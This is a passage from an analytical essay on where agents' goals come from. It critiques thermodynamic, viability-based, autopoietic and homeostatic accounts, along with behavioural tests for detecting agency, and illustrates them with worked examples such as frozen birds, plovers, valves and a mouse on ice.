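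Predicting observations and extracting work efficiently can conflict. In one example from Fiderer and colleagues, action 0 always leads to observation 0, and action 1 leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that picks its actions by tossing a coin, and then forgets them, can extract up to 0.19 units of work per round. The most efficient agent also forgets its actions, but it chooses action 0 about 71% of the time and can extract 0.27 units. An agent that remembers its last action predicts its observations better, but its action then has no entropy given its memory, so it can't extract any work. Fiderer and colleagues prove that no agent in this environment, however large its memory, can maximise both prediction and work efficiency. Thermodynamic efficiency therefore doesn't always favour prediction, which is central to the free energy principle and many other theories.

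The bound concerns the physics of processing information and leaves out the chemical energy in food, because it assumes that all the states that carry information have the same energy. The best agent's 0.27 units amount to less than 10⁻²¹ joules, which is negligible compared with the energy in a meal.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* defines the third energy measure, empowerment per joule, as the most bits of control an agent can get for each joule its actions use on average. At room temperature, the natural benchmark is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far more than any existing machine achieves.

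The result depends on which energy we count. A robot that can reliably turn left or right, using 2 joules per turn, has 0.5 bits of control per joule. If its electronics use another 8 joules in the same time, it has 0.1 bits per joule. The paper gives a more extreme example for learning, in which an agent that receives blank memory from outside can record information while giving off almost no heat, because the energy needed to blank the memory was used outside the agent. The paper therefore recommends counting all the energy used within a stated boundary.

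These results limit what any agent can do with a given amount of energy, whatever its goal. A robot that collects cans and one that scatters them could extract the same work and have the same control per joule. Either quantity could serve as an objective, but someone would have to choose it. It would also be a strange goal for an animal, since a bird that maximised control per joule might prefer blinking to building a nest.

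Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with specific goals to future research. One suggestion is to present rewards as predictable observations, so that an agent that maximises work would pursue them. That would bring back reward as a designer's choice of which events to make predictable.

### Frozen birds

Viability is supposed to provide the goal that thermodynamics does not, but negative entropy is a poor measure of survival. A corpse in a freezer keeps its structure for years, so a population of identical frozen corpses has low entropy and can score as highly viable. A frozen corpse still wouldn't qualify as an agent under the theory, because, like a rock, it doesn't use information.

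In the example of the two food sites, suppose the birds live somewhere so cold that all dead birds freeze into the same state. Suppose also that a second kind of bird remembers the right site and always flies to the other one. The table gives entropies and values in bits.

| | Entropy, memory intact | Entropy, memory scrambled | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to the food, dead birds decay | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
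| Flies to the empty site, dead birds decay | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Flies to the food, dead birds freeze | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies to the empty site, dead birds freeze | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When dead birds decay, the measure correctly shows that the second kind of bird would be better off without its memory. When they freeze, it gives both kinds the same positive value, although one kind always survives and the other always dies.

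Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognise that a population can have low entropy without being in a viable state, and that a human who turned into a rhinoceros would not lose any viability as measured by entropy. One alternative they discuss is to measure how far the system is from thermodynamic equilibrium, but this distance is often undefined for systems that exchange energy with their surroundings. It also wouldn't always distinguish a dead organism from a living one, because a frozen bird still contains a lot of chemical energy and so is far from equilibrium.

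The other alternative to entropy is the probability that the system is in one of its viable states. This measure gives the right answer for frozen birds, since the memory is worth 0.5 to the bird that finds food and −0.5 to the bird that avoids it. But the researcher has to specify which states are viable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert preferred entropy partly because nobody can list the viable states of even a bacterium. Sowinski and colleagues used expected lifetime, which also requires the researcher to decide when the agent is dead, though in their model this was simply when its energy ran out.

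### Survival and other goals

Even a perfect measure of survival would misdescribe animals that risk their lives for their young. A plover that sees a fox near its nest may pretend to have a broken wing and lure the fox away. Suppose a fox comes near on half of days, and the trick always saves the chicks, which would otherwise die, but gets the parent killed one time in ten. The parent then survives 95% of days and the chicks survive all of them. If we scramble the plover's information about the fox, so that it performs the trick on a random half of days, the parent's survival rises to 97.5% and the chicks' falls to 75%.

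If viability means the parent plover's survival, seeing the fox has negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information with negative value as misrepresentation, in which a system is mistaken about the world. But the plover is right about where the fox is. The information counts as harmful only if we assume that the plover's goal is to save itself.

We could make the whole family the system, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow a population to count as one. Or we could keep the single bird and measure its viability by its offspring. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe an established theory of this kind that values information by the extra growth it makes possible. Suppose a plant can produce two types of seed, one that grows only in wet years and one that grows only in dry years, and that the two kinds of year are equally common. Without a forecast,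 it does best in the long run by producing equal numbers of each. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, it should make 80% of its seeds the type that suits the forecast. Its growth rate then rises by 0.28 bits a year, which equals the mutual information between forecast and weather, so its population grows by a factor of 1.21 a year relative to plants without a forecast.

Even molecules might benefit from information about their surroundings. *Information bounds production in replicator systems* (Piñero, Sowinski et al., 2025) models molecules that copy themselves in a reactor with changing conditions, and derives limits on how far information can raise their output. The molecules have no sense organs, but the mixture of types left over from one period can act as a memory of recent conditions, which helps if the next period is likely to be similar. Piñero and colleagues propose an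 experiment to detect this effect.

Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, avoids choosing between survival and growth by dropping viability altogether. On this proposal, information is meaningful to the extent that scrambling it changes the future of the wider system. Bartlett's example is the Buddha, whose ideas changed the world without making much difference to how long he lived or to the survival of his family line. The proposed measure is

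D(p, p̂) / number of bits scrambled

where p and p̂ are the distributions of later states without and with scrambling, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

This divergence depends on how easily we could tell the two futures apart, not on what is at stake, and it cannot exceed 1 bit. A bit that determines whether a leaf falls to the left or the right can therefore score as highly as one that determines whether a species survives. Without viability, we can use the measure to identify information that has effects, but not to judge whether those effects are good or bad for anything.

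The theory's goals come from viability, but accounts differ somewhat on where viability comes from. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, describe it as emerging from the dynamics of the agent and its environment. In the 2018 paper, the scientist who analyses the system determines the viability function. Later applications support the 2018 account, since researchers chose lifetime as the measure for a forager and area covered for daisies. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition of semantic information to information that a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence, which lets an engineer specify any goal.

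Kolchinsky and Wolpert still think that a viability function is less arbitrary than a utility function, because it applies to any physical system and because almost any goal that takes time to achieve requires the agent to go on existing. The second reason is a good one for expecting most agents to protect themselves, but it makes survival a means to their goals, and the plover shows that an agent's goals can conflict with its survival.

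They also suggest that viability might be derived objectively from a system's attractors, the states it tends to settle into and remain in. But death is also an attractor for a living thing, and a more permanent one than life. We can learn from the dynamics that a bird stays alive for years and stays dead for ever, but not that only being dead counts as failure.

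## Self-maintaining organisation as the source of goals

Measures of viability require a researcher to decide that death counts as failure. Some theoretical biologists think this standard comes from the organism itself, because an organism consists of processes that stop unless they keep rebuilding one another. On their view, food is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would soon stop existing without it.

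### Systems that produce themselves

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for this kind of organisation. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually makes the components it depends on, and so keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. A bacterium's enzymes make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. The system is also precarious, meaning each process would run down without the others. A crystal forms spontaneously, but once formed it needs no further work to persist.

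*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes closure of constraints, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio's more exact version of the idea. A constraint directs a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. A system has closure if each of its constraints is regenerated by processes that depend on its other constraints. A thermostat lacks closure because nothing in it regenerates the switch that constrains the heater.

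A candle flame is a harder case because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. One reason to exclude it is that a flame doesn't make its wick, whereas a bacterium makes its own enzymes and membrane. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) excludes flames because they use up the conditions for their own existence as fast as possible. That is a weaker reason, since bacteria in a sealed dish also eat until they starve.

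Closure is also hard to measure. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) proposes a test based on work by Mossio and the philosopher Alvaro Moreno. To pass, a system must have energy flowing through it, and its own past must predict its future much better than its surroundings do. A battery-powered clock that runs slightly slow in cold weather might pass, even though none of its parts makes another. The test detects systems that keep themselves going in a regular way, which is not quite the same as producing themselves.

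### Doing better or worse while alive

A system either produces itself or it doesn't. A bacterium running out of sugar still produces itself, just as one with plenty does, so self-production (autopoiesis) alone doesn't explain why the first is worse off. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore adds a further condition, adaptivity. An adaptive system regulates its own state and its relation to its surroundings to avoid reaching the limits of survival. The bacterium, for example, has to respond to the shrinking sugar supply while it still can.

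Adaptivity and self-production together give a system a norm that does not depend on a designer. A bacterium that never finds food falls apart, regardless of what anyone wants from it. The thermostat lacked such a norm, so it failed this part of the test of agency.

### A bacterium steered by its metabolism

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes a simulated bacterium of this kind. (Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals.) The bacterium's metabolism is a single reaction, in which a catalyst turns an energy source and a raw material into more catalyst and some waste. The catalyst also decays, so it disappears if supplies run out.

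The bacterium either runs in a straight line or tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. The more catalyst it contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed bacterium tumbles so often that it hardly moves, while a hungry one tumbles less and travels farther. It has no sensors for food and receives no reward signal.

Egbert and colleagues placed 100 of these bacteria at even intervals in a square and varied the chemicals around them:

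- *One source of food.* The bacteria gathered round it.
- *A second kind of food everywhere.* They stayed spread out, because they could live anywhere.
- *Two sources, then a chemical that blocks the use of one.* They left the food they could no longer use and kept gathering at the other.
- *A poison that interferes with the metabolism.* They moved away from it, although nothing in the model detects poison.

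Some real bacteria behave similarly. *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't metabolise. *Escherichia coli* is a weaker example. The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that it swims towards some chemicals it can't use, though later experiments found that metabolism also affects its swimming.

Suppose we reverse the wiring so that the bacterium tumbles when it has little catalyst and runs when it has a lot. It will leave food and linger where there is none. This changes what the bacterium does but not what is good for it, because it still needs food and its catalyst will run out. The bacterium's needs therefore determine which wiring is right, whereas most of the theories considered so far contain nothing that determines which preferences or objective are right.

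However, the simulation supports this argument less than it might seem to. Egbert and colleagues concede that the behaviour doesn't strictly require the catalyst to promote its own production. A simpler reaction that turned food into some product would give much the same results, so the swimming is not evidence of self-production. The membrane and motor are also present from the start and never decay. A simulated bacterium with no catalyst left would keep swimming until it hit a wall. Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the effects they wanted, and describe the model as a proof of concept.

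### From needs to goals

The reversed bacterium needs food, but it would be odd to call food its goal. Its organisation determines what would keep it going, but its behaviour is directed at something else. Needing something is therefore not enough to make it a goal. Adaptivity supplies part of what is missing by requiring the system to act on its needs.

A goal also doesn't require a need. When *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it can't use, it seems to be pursuing something that does nothing for its survival. We could call this a mistake, since the bacterium responds to the chemical only because similar ones feed it. But that explanation relies on the history of the species, and in this theory norms were supposed to come from the individual's present organisation.

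Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make the stronger claim that being mortal and part of the environment necessitates an agent's drive to maintain itself. They call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it can never act again. But a robot that could wreck itself on a staircase is mortal whether or not its program avoids stairs. Robots that avoid stairs will last longer, so most surviving robots will eventually be of that kind. This is a reason to expect self-preservation among survivors, but mortality does not produce the drive in any particular robot.

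A more basic doubt is whether persisting is good for the thing that persists. "The bacterium needs sugar" may mean only that it will stop without sugar, just as a flame will stop without oxygen. *Living systems* compares the enactive approach, to which Di Paolo's work belongs, with Maturana's original theory on whether living things differ from the rest of nature in a way that requires us to speak of purposes and values. A defender of the enactive view can reply that when a bacterium dies, there is no longer anything for which events could go well or badly. This is true, but it shows only that survival is a precondition of everything else that is good for the bacterium, not that survival is itself the bacterium's goal.

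We also have to decide which system's survival sets the norm. A human cell infected by a virus often dismantles itself, which protects its neighbours. The cell produces its own components, so on this account its norm should be its own survival, yet its own machinery destroys it. The body seems to set the norm for human cells, because they depend on it. But most organisms depend on others to some extent, and closure alone doesn't determine how much dependence shifts the norm to the larger system.

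### Reward as a return to setpoints

One can also start from the body's needs and keep reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, represent an animal's internal state by several variables, such as temperature and glucose, each with a setpoint. The animal's drive is its distance from the setpoints, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

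D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its setpoint, and n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. Keramati and Gutkin get realistic behaviour when n > m > 1.

If n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of water and otherwise satisfied has a drive of √(3⁴) = 9. Drinking one unit lowers the drive to 4, so the reward is 5. The next two units give rewards of 3 and 1, and a fourth, which takes the animal past its setpoint, gives −1. The animal prefers one certain unit of water, with a reward of 5, to a coin toss between no water and two units, with an average reward of 4. If the animal were also 4 units short of food, the first unit of water would give a reward of only 1.9, because hunger makes thirst matter less.

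Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from the setpoints, provided that it discounts the future. In discrete time, the rewards add up to

Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so the total is highest when the later deviations are smallest. If γ is 1 and the period is finite, all the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last states matter. An animal with a drive of 9 could then drink at once, or first let its drive rise to 25 and drink afterwards, and earn 9 either way. With γ at 0.9, the first course earns 9 and the second 6.5. This gives animals a reason to discount future rewards, though it doesn't fix the rate.

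The theory still has a reward signal and an objective. It explains why water is rewarding, but only by reference to a setpoint. An animal with a temperature setpoint of 46°C will pursue 46°C, and nothing in the formula makes that a mistake, although Keramati and Gutkin note that an animal can't recover from a temperature above 45°C. The formula also doesn't include a point of death. In one simulation, 100,000 learners began 30 units from their setpoint, and the furthest any of them strayed was 61 units. If the fatal distance had been 50, at least one would have died.

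Experiments that Keramati and Gutkin discuss also show that what an animal works for can differ from what it needs. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Animals also seek out saccharine, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin explain both results by supposing that the brain estimates the benefit of food and drink from taste. So even where bodily need explains why there is a reward, the animal pursues an imperfect sign of what it needs.

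Hamidi and Deacon object to combining all of an animal's needs into one number, arguing that a need with a lethal limit works more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. Suppose that foraging carries a 2% risk of death each day, that hiding carries none, and that an animal must keep its average daily risk to 1%. To get as much food as possible within that limit, it should forage on half the days. No Markov reward can make this mixture the only optimal policy, just as none can for playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. The 1% limit itself still needs an explanation.

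### Whether evolution explains where reward comes from

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determines the setpoints. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this only defers the question of where goals come from. Reinforcement learning takes reward as given, homeostatic theories derive it from setpoints, and biologists attribute the setpoints to evolution. But natural selection can operate only on things that already maintain themselves and reproduce, so it can't explain how such things first arose. Hamidi and Deacon add that evolution has no purposes, so it can't be the agent whose goals we are trying to explain.

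Hamidi and Deacon propose to end the regress with a hypothetical chemical system called an autogen, in which some molecules catalyse one another's production and others assemble into a container. Either process alone would use up its materials and stop. But the catalysis also produces the molecules that form the container, so containers tend to form where catalysis is fastest, and they keep the catalysts together. If a container breaks, catalysis starts again and a new one forms. They hold that this system has a norm of its own, because it can succeed or fail at persisting.

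A defender of evolved reward can reply that an explanation doesn't have to explain its own preconditions. We can explain a valley by the river that cut it without explaining where the Earth's water came from. Selection can explain why a mammal's temperature setpoint is near 37°C even if nobody knows how life began. The autogen can't explain this, since it has no temperature setpoint. It also doesn't explain why a bird risks its life for its chicks, which selection explains rather well.

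The defender can also question where Hamidi and Deacon stop their argument, because chemistry, like evolution, has no purposes. If a system with a norm can arise from chemical reactions, evolution's lack of purposes is no reason to deny that it can produce creatures with goals.

The regress argument establishes that selection needs individuals that can live or die, so a complete theory of agency has to explain how they originate, but it doesn't establish that their goals come from self-maintenance rather than selection. Hamidi and Deacon regard the autogen's kind of agency as necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency, and say they have not shown how such a process could start an evolutionary process in the brain.

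### Systems that change their own organisation

Self-maintenance seems similar to the free energy principle, in which a thing that exists keeps returning to its characteristic states. Several of the principle's supporters have said that it includes autopoiesis, but enactive theorists disagree. They point out that the modeller identifies a Markov blanket in the statistics, whereas a cell has to make its own boundary. They object mainly to the steady state, the fixed distribution over states that most versions of the principle assume.

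Adaptivity often requires an organism to change the rules that govern its own behaviour. A caterpillar that only kept to its usual states would never become a butterfly, and a person who learns to drive acquires habits that change what they can do next. A bacterium heading for starvation has to alter its relation to its surroundings rather than return to an established pattern. Enactive theorists conclude that an organism can't be adaptive in this sense and also remain in a steady state.

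*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) adds that the environment has to be in a steady state too. But someone who flies to a conference keeps a steady body temperature while their surroundings change. Assuming a steady environment removes most of the problem of explaining how a body stays stable in an unstable world. Kathryn Nave renews the enactive criticism in a 2025 book. According to the summary in MIT Learn's *A Drive to Survive* (2026), Nave argues that organisms are inherently unstable, so a theory built around stability can't adequately explain them.

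One answer is to treat a whole life as a single steady state with many phases. This could work for routines that recur, such as sleeping and waking, but not for metamorphosis, which happens once to each insect. A population of insects might have a steady proportion of caterpillars and butterflies over many generations, but that steady state belongs to the population, and we wanted to explain the behaviour of an individual.

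Another answer is that the steady state only has to hold approximately and for a while. A bacterium's chemistry may be nearly steady for an hour, and the principle might describe it well during that hour. Enactive theorists reply that we would then need another theory to explain when the approximation fails and what happens between steady periods, when an organism learns or develops.

The most promising answer is to give up the steady state and work with whole paths, as *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* does. This removes the direct contradiction, though the field has not entirely dropped the assumption, which de Vries still listed in 2026. The path version keeps a fixed set of variables and fixed equations, which enactive theorists would also reject, but that part of their objection is weaker. If a bacterium begins to make a new enzyme, we can say either that its equations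 have changed or that the enzyme was always a variable and has just risen from zero. A modeller who knew every enzyme the bacterium might make could always choose the second description. In practice nobody has such a list, so the modeller has to add the new variable after the organism has changed.

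## Detecting agents from observed behaviour

To tell whether a system maintains itself, an observer has to know how its parts depend on one another, and often doesn't. Several researchers have proposed tests for agency that rely on a record of what a system senses and does, or on experiments that change its surroundings. Some of these tests are defined without reference to goals.

### Choice, effect and asymmetry

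Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a test that uses only the statistics of a system's state S, its action A and the next state S′. The system has agency if it meets three conditions:

- *Choice:* H(A | S) > 0. Knowing the state leaves some uncertainty about the action.
- *Effect:* I(A; S′ | S) > 0. Knowing the action as well as the state helps to predict what happens next.
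- *Predictive asymmetry:* ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) is not zero. Predicting the outcome from the state and action is easier or harder than working back from the outcome to the state and action.

They also define a measure of how tightly the three variables are linked, called bi-predictability:

P = I(S, A; S′) / [ H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) ]

P can't exceed 0.5 in classical physics. Hafez and colleagues calculated P and ΔH for a simulated double pendulum, which moves chaotically but takes no actions, and for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot under the control of a trained reinforcement learning program:

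| | P | ΔH |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 0.48 | about 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.33 | −0.56 |

They interpret the robot's lower P and its asymmetry as signs of agency, but both follow largely from the definitions. Each term of ΔH is the joint entropy of all three variables minus the entropy of the variables we already know, so the joint entropy cancels and ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, A). In a stationary process, whose statistics don't change over time, S′ has the same entropy as S. Then

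ΔH = H(S) − H(S, A) = −H(A | S)

The asymmetry is therefore the negative of the choice, so it adds nothing to the test. The pendulum has no actions, so its asymmetry must be about zero. A series of coin tosses would also have zero asymmetry, even though they are random. The lower P is no more informative, because the numerator can't exceed H(S′). P therefore can't exceed H(S) / [2H(S) + H(A)], which is below 0.5 whenever the actions have any entropy.

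Suppose an electronic coin toss opens or closes a water valve at every step. The state is the valve's position and the action is the result of the toss. The current position leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss, and the toss completely determines the next position, so the valve meets the conditions for choice and effect. Its P is 1/3, about the same as the robot's, and its ΔH is −1 bit. If we bias the coin so that the valve is open 13% of the time, ΔH is −0.56 bits and P is still 1/3. So a valve with no goal can match both of HalfCheetah's figures, if those are also in bits.

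The test can also reject systems that pursue a goal. A chess program that always plays the move it calculates to be best has no choice in this sense, because the position determines the move.

The measures may still help detect when something has gone wrong. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the running robot in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. An alarm based on P, ΔH and the two terms of ΔH detected 89% of the disturbances, while one based on reward detected 44%. An alarm based on four measures has more chances to go off, but each measure on its own also reacted faster than reward. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) develops this use for deployed reinforcement learning systems. However, a measure can detect a change in how a robot interacts with its surroundings without detecting agency.

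Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, offers another measure that doesn't refer to goals. Two models predict what a system will sense next, but only one is given the system's latest action. The agency gain is the squared error of the uninformed model minus that of the informed one. To check that the advantage depends on the action's effect, Ye replaces the informed model's action input with zero and checks whether its error jumps. The valve passes this test too. If we score its positions as 0 and 1, a model given the toss predicts them perfectly, while the best prediction without it is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25.

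One of Ye's experiments does distinguish the valve from a more sophisticated system. Ye trained small neural networks to register whether they were currently acting. In one group, the network's internal state determined its actions, while in the other, statistically similar noise replaced those actions. After Ye removed the part of the training that rewarded this awareness, the first group was still right 94.9% of the time and the second only 53.9%, close to chance. The valve has nothing inside it that could register its own activity. But the experiment detects systems that track what they are doing, whether or not they are doing it for a purpose.

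### Rules that change

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone can mislead us, because very different mechanisms can produce it. (Brett Kagan also led the experiment with neurons that play Pong.) They sort systems by how they process information:

- *Reactive systems* pass on their input, perhaps scaled up or down, and have no memory.
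- *Stateful systems* respond to past as well as present inputs, but by a fixed rule.
- *Adaptive systems* change the rule itself as a result of what they have done.

In symbols, an adaptive system applies a rule T to its input I to produce an output R, which then helps to determine the next rule:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Kagan and colleagues propose that only adaptive systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They illustrate this with a simulated memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. When the voltage rises and falls repeatedly, a graph of current against voltage forms a loop. An ordinary memristor retraces the same loop each time, which shows that it has memory but follows a fixed rule. When they made the device's sensitivity adjust to its recent activity, the loop gradually drifted.

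The coin-switched valve fails this condition, as it should. An ordinary thermostat fails too, but it is less clear why. The paper lists on/off thermostats as reactive and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between fully on and fully off, as stateful. In a reactive system, one should be able to work out the input from the output, apart from noise, but one can't tell from a heater being on whether the room is at 15 degrees or 18. The paper's simulated "thermostat" doesn't clarify much either, because it changes its setting on a fixed schedule regardless of its input.

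The proposal could rule out some false positives if used as a necessary condition. But the adaptive memristor meets the condition, so we still need a way to tell which adaptive systems have goals.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, or by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it would do given its beliefs and desires. He called the second approach the intentional stance. We find it more useful for animals than for planets.

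Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. A device model describes a system by its responses to particular inputs. An agent model describes it by a goal, and assumes that it usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. The observer considers many models of each kind and starts with even odds between the two kinds. By Bayes' theorem,

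P(agent | behaviour) = L(agent) / [ L(agent) + L(device) ]

where L is the average probability that models of that kind give to the observed actions.

Suppose a triangle moves ten squares along a corridor, towards a red balloon and away from three others. If the triangle wants the red balloon and makes mistakes at some unknown rate, with every rate equally likely, the probability of ten correct moves out of ten is 1/11. The red balloon is one of four possible goals, so the probability of these moves if the triangle is an agent is about 1/44. A device responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which here stay the same throughout. If we know nothing about which of four directions it favours, the probability that it makes this same move ten times is 1/286. If agent and device were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the triangle is an agent is now 0.87.

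Orseau and colleagues tested the method by choosing paths for a triangle in a small grid with walls and four balloons. The table gives −ln L, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
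| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with 92% probability |

These results are sensible, and the third shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient to qualify. But the verdict depends on which models the observer includes. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. With agent models that never change their goal, the score was 92.1 for an agent and 64.5 for a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent's score fell to 30.3 and the verdict reversed. In the corridor example, if the observer had considered 100 possible goals instead of four, the probability that the triangle is an agent would have dropped from 0.87 to 0.21.

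Considering every possible program and favouring short ones does not easily avoid such choices, because a device's program can itself contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of the planner, however long we watch it. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty does not count the time agent models spend planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals, with its size left to the observer.

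The thermostat is a borderline case because its switching rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo takes a huge list of numbers to specify, but we can describe its behaviour fairly well by saying that it wants to win. The network therefore qualifies as an agent even though it only reacts to the present position. It fails Kagan and colleagues' condition if nothing in it changes as it plays.

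### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine

Orseau and colleagues ask which description predicts behaviour better. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume we already know how a system works and ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational actions.

Their system is a machine that receives an input at each step, moves to a new internal state and produces an output that depends only on that state. The interpreter supplies a POMDP, including its hidden states and rewards, and a map ψ that assigns to each internal state m a belief about the hidden states. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

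- *Consistent beliefs:* after each input, the machine's new state must represent the belief that Bayes' theorem gives, starting from the old belief.
- *Optimal actions:* the machine's output ω(m) must be the best action for its current belief, so ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is the optimal policy for the POMDP.

Requiring beliefs to be consistent rules out many interpretations. Suppose a robot's warning lamp is right 80% of the time and the battery's charge doesn't change. If the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the battery being low, one warning should raise that probability to 0.8, and a second should raise it to 0.94. If the robot's controller is in the same internal state after two warnings as after one, we can't interpret it as having these beliefs.

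Biehl and Virgo's example is based on a decision problem with two hidden states, which E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of hidden state 1. If the number is 0 and the machine receives input 1, it moves to 0.25. Under the POMDP, hidden state 1 then has a prior probability of 1/2, and input 1 has a probability of 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2, so Bayes' theorem also gives 0.25. The machine takes one action when its number is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise. (Biehl and Virgo describe the problem's payoffs as rewards, but the machine's choices make sense only if we read the payoffs as costs, which Sondik's paper set out to minimise.)

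An interpretation depends only on the machine, and the hidden states it refers to need not exist. Biehl and Virgo's machine could therefore reason consistently about a world quite unlike the one it is in. In the free energy principle, by contrast, a cell in its typical state encodes the correct belief by construction.

But the conditions exclude very little when the interpreter can choose any POMDP. If a machine's next state depends only on its present state and input, the interpreter can treat the machine's own internal state as the hidden state, about which the machine is always certain, and reward whatever the machine already does. The beliefs then update correctly and every action is optimal, even for the broken thermostat. The coin-switched valve fails the conditions if the coin is inside it, because the same belief and input can lead to two different outputs, and an optimal policy gives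 each belief a single action. Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to a machine together with a POMDP, so their definition determines which goals we can attribute to a machine but not whether it really has them.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses this problem with a graded measure. The observer can define goals over variables other than the system's own actions, such as the temperature of the room, so that the broken thermostat's constant output does not count as evidence of a goal to produce it.

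### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The paper argues that a test for agency has to consider what a system would do in other circumstances, using the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by the result, the rock is the best possible device for stopping the water. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay as it is, while a plumber would fetch a bigger plug.

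They illustrate the idea with a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and tries to go left or right. It goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. An experimenter can then change one thing at a time, while keeping everything else fixed:

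- *The cheese moves.* If it is on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that knows this will switch to going left.
- *The ice gets worse.* If the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, it will also do better to try to go left.
- *The cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up.* The mouse now has no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

The mouse's choice is a decision because the mouse adapts it to its consequences. The last experiment shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing else in this model, but the mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is likely to be. The method therefore identifies the cheese as the goal. The experimenter doesn't need to know beforehand which variable is the decision or what the mouse wants.

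Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change, which no animal does. The agent must also be able to learn about the change, for instance by running the maze many times. The length of this learning period matters because the procedure would classify a mouse that had no time to learn as a non-agent, like a rock.

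A thermostat is not an agent under this test because it doesn't change its policy. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler that runs off the same switch, the thermostat will still close the switch below 20 degrees, which now makes a cold room colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They also say that when a program is trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts.

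This criterion may exclude some standard examples of agency. If we rewired a bacterium so that the signal to swim made it tumble, it would presumably go on sending the same signals as before. A single bacterium would then not count as an agent, though a population of bacteria might, because it could evolve to compensate. In the comments on *Discovering agents*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, one reader asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replies that reflexes would have been different if their effects had been different, so a reflex "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". The author distinguishes such inherited agency from that of "proper agents" such as humans, who can adapt without evolving again.

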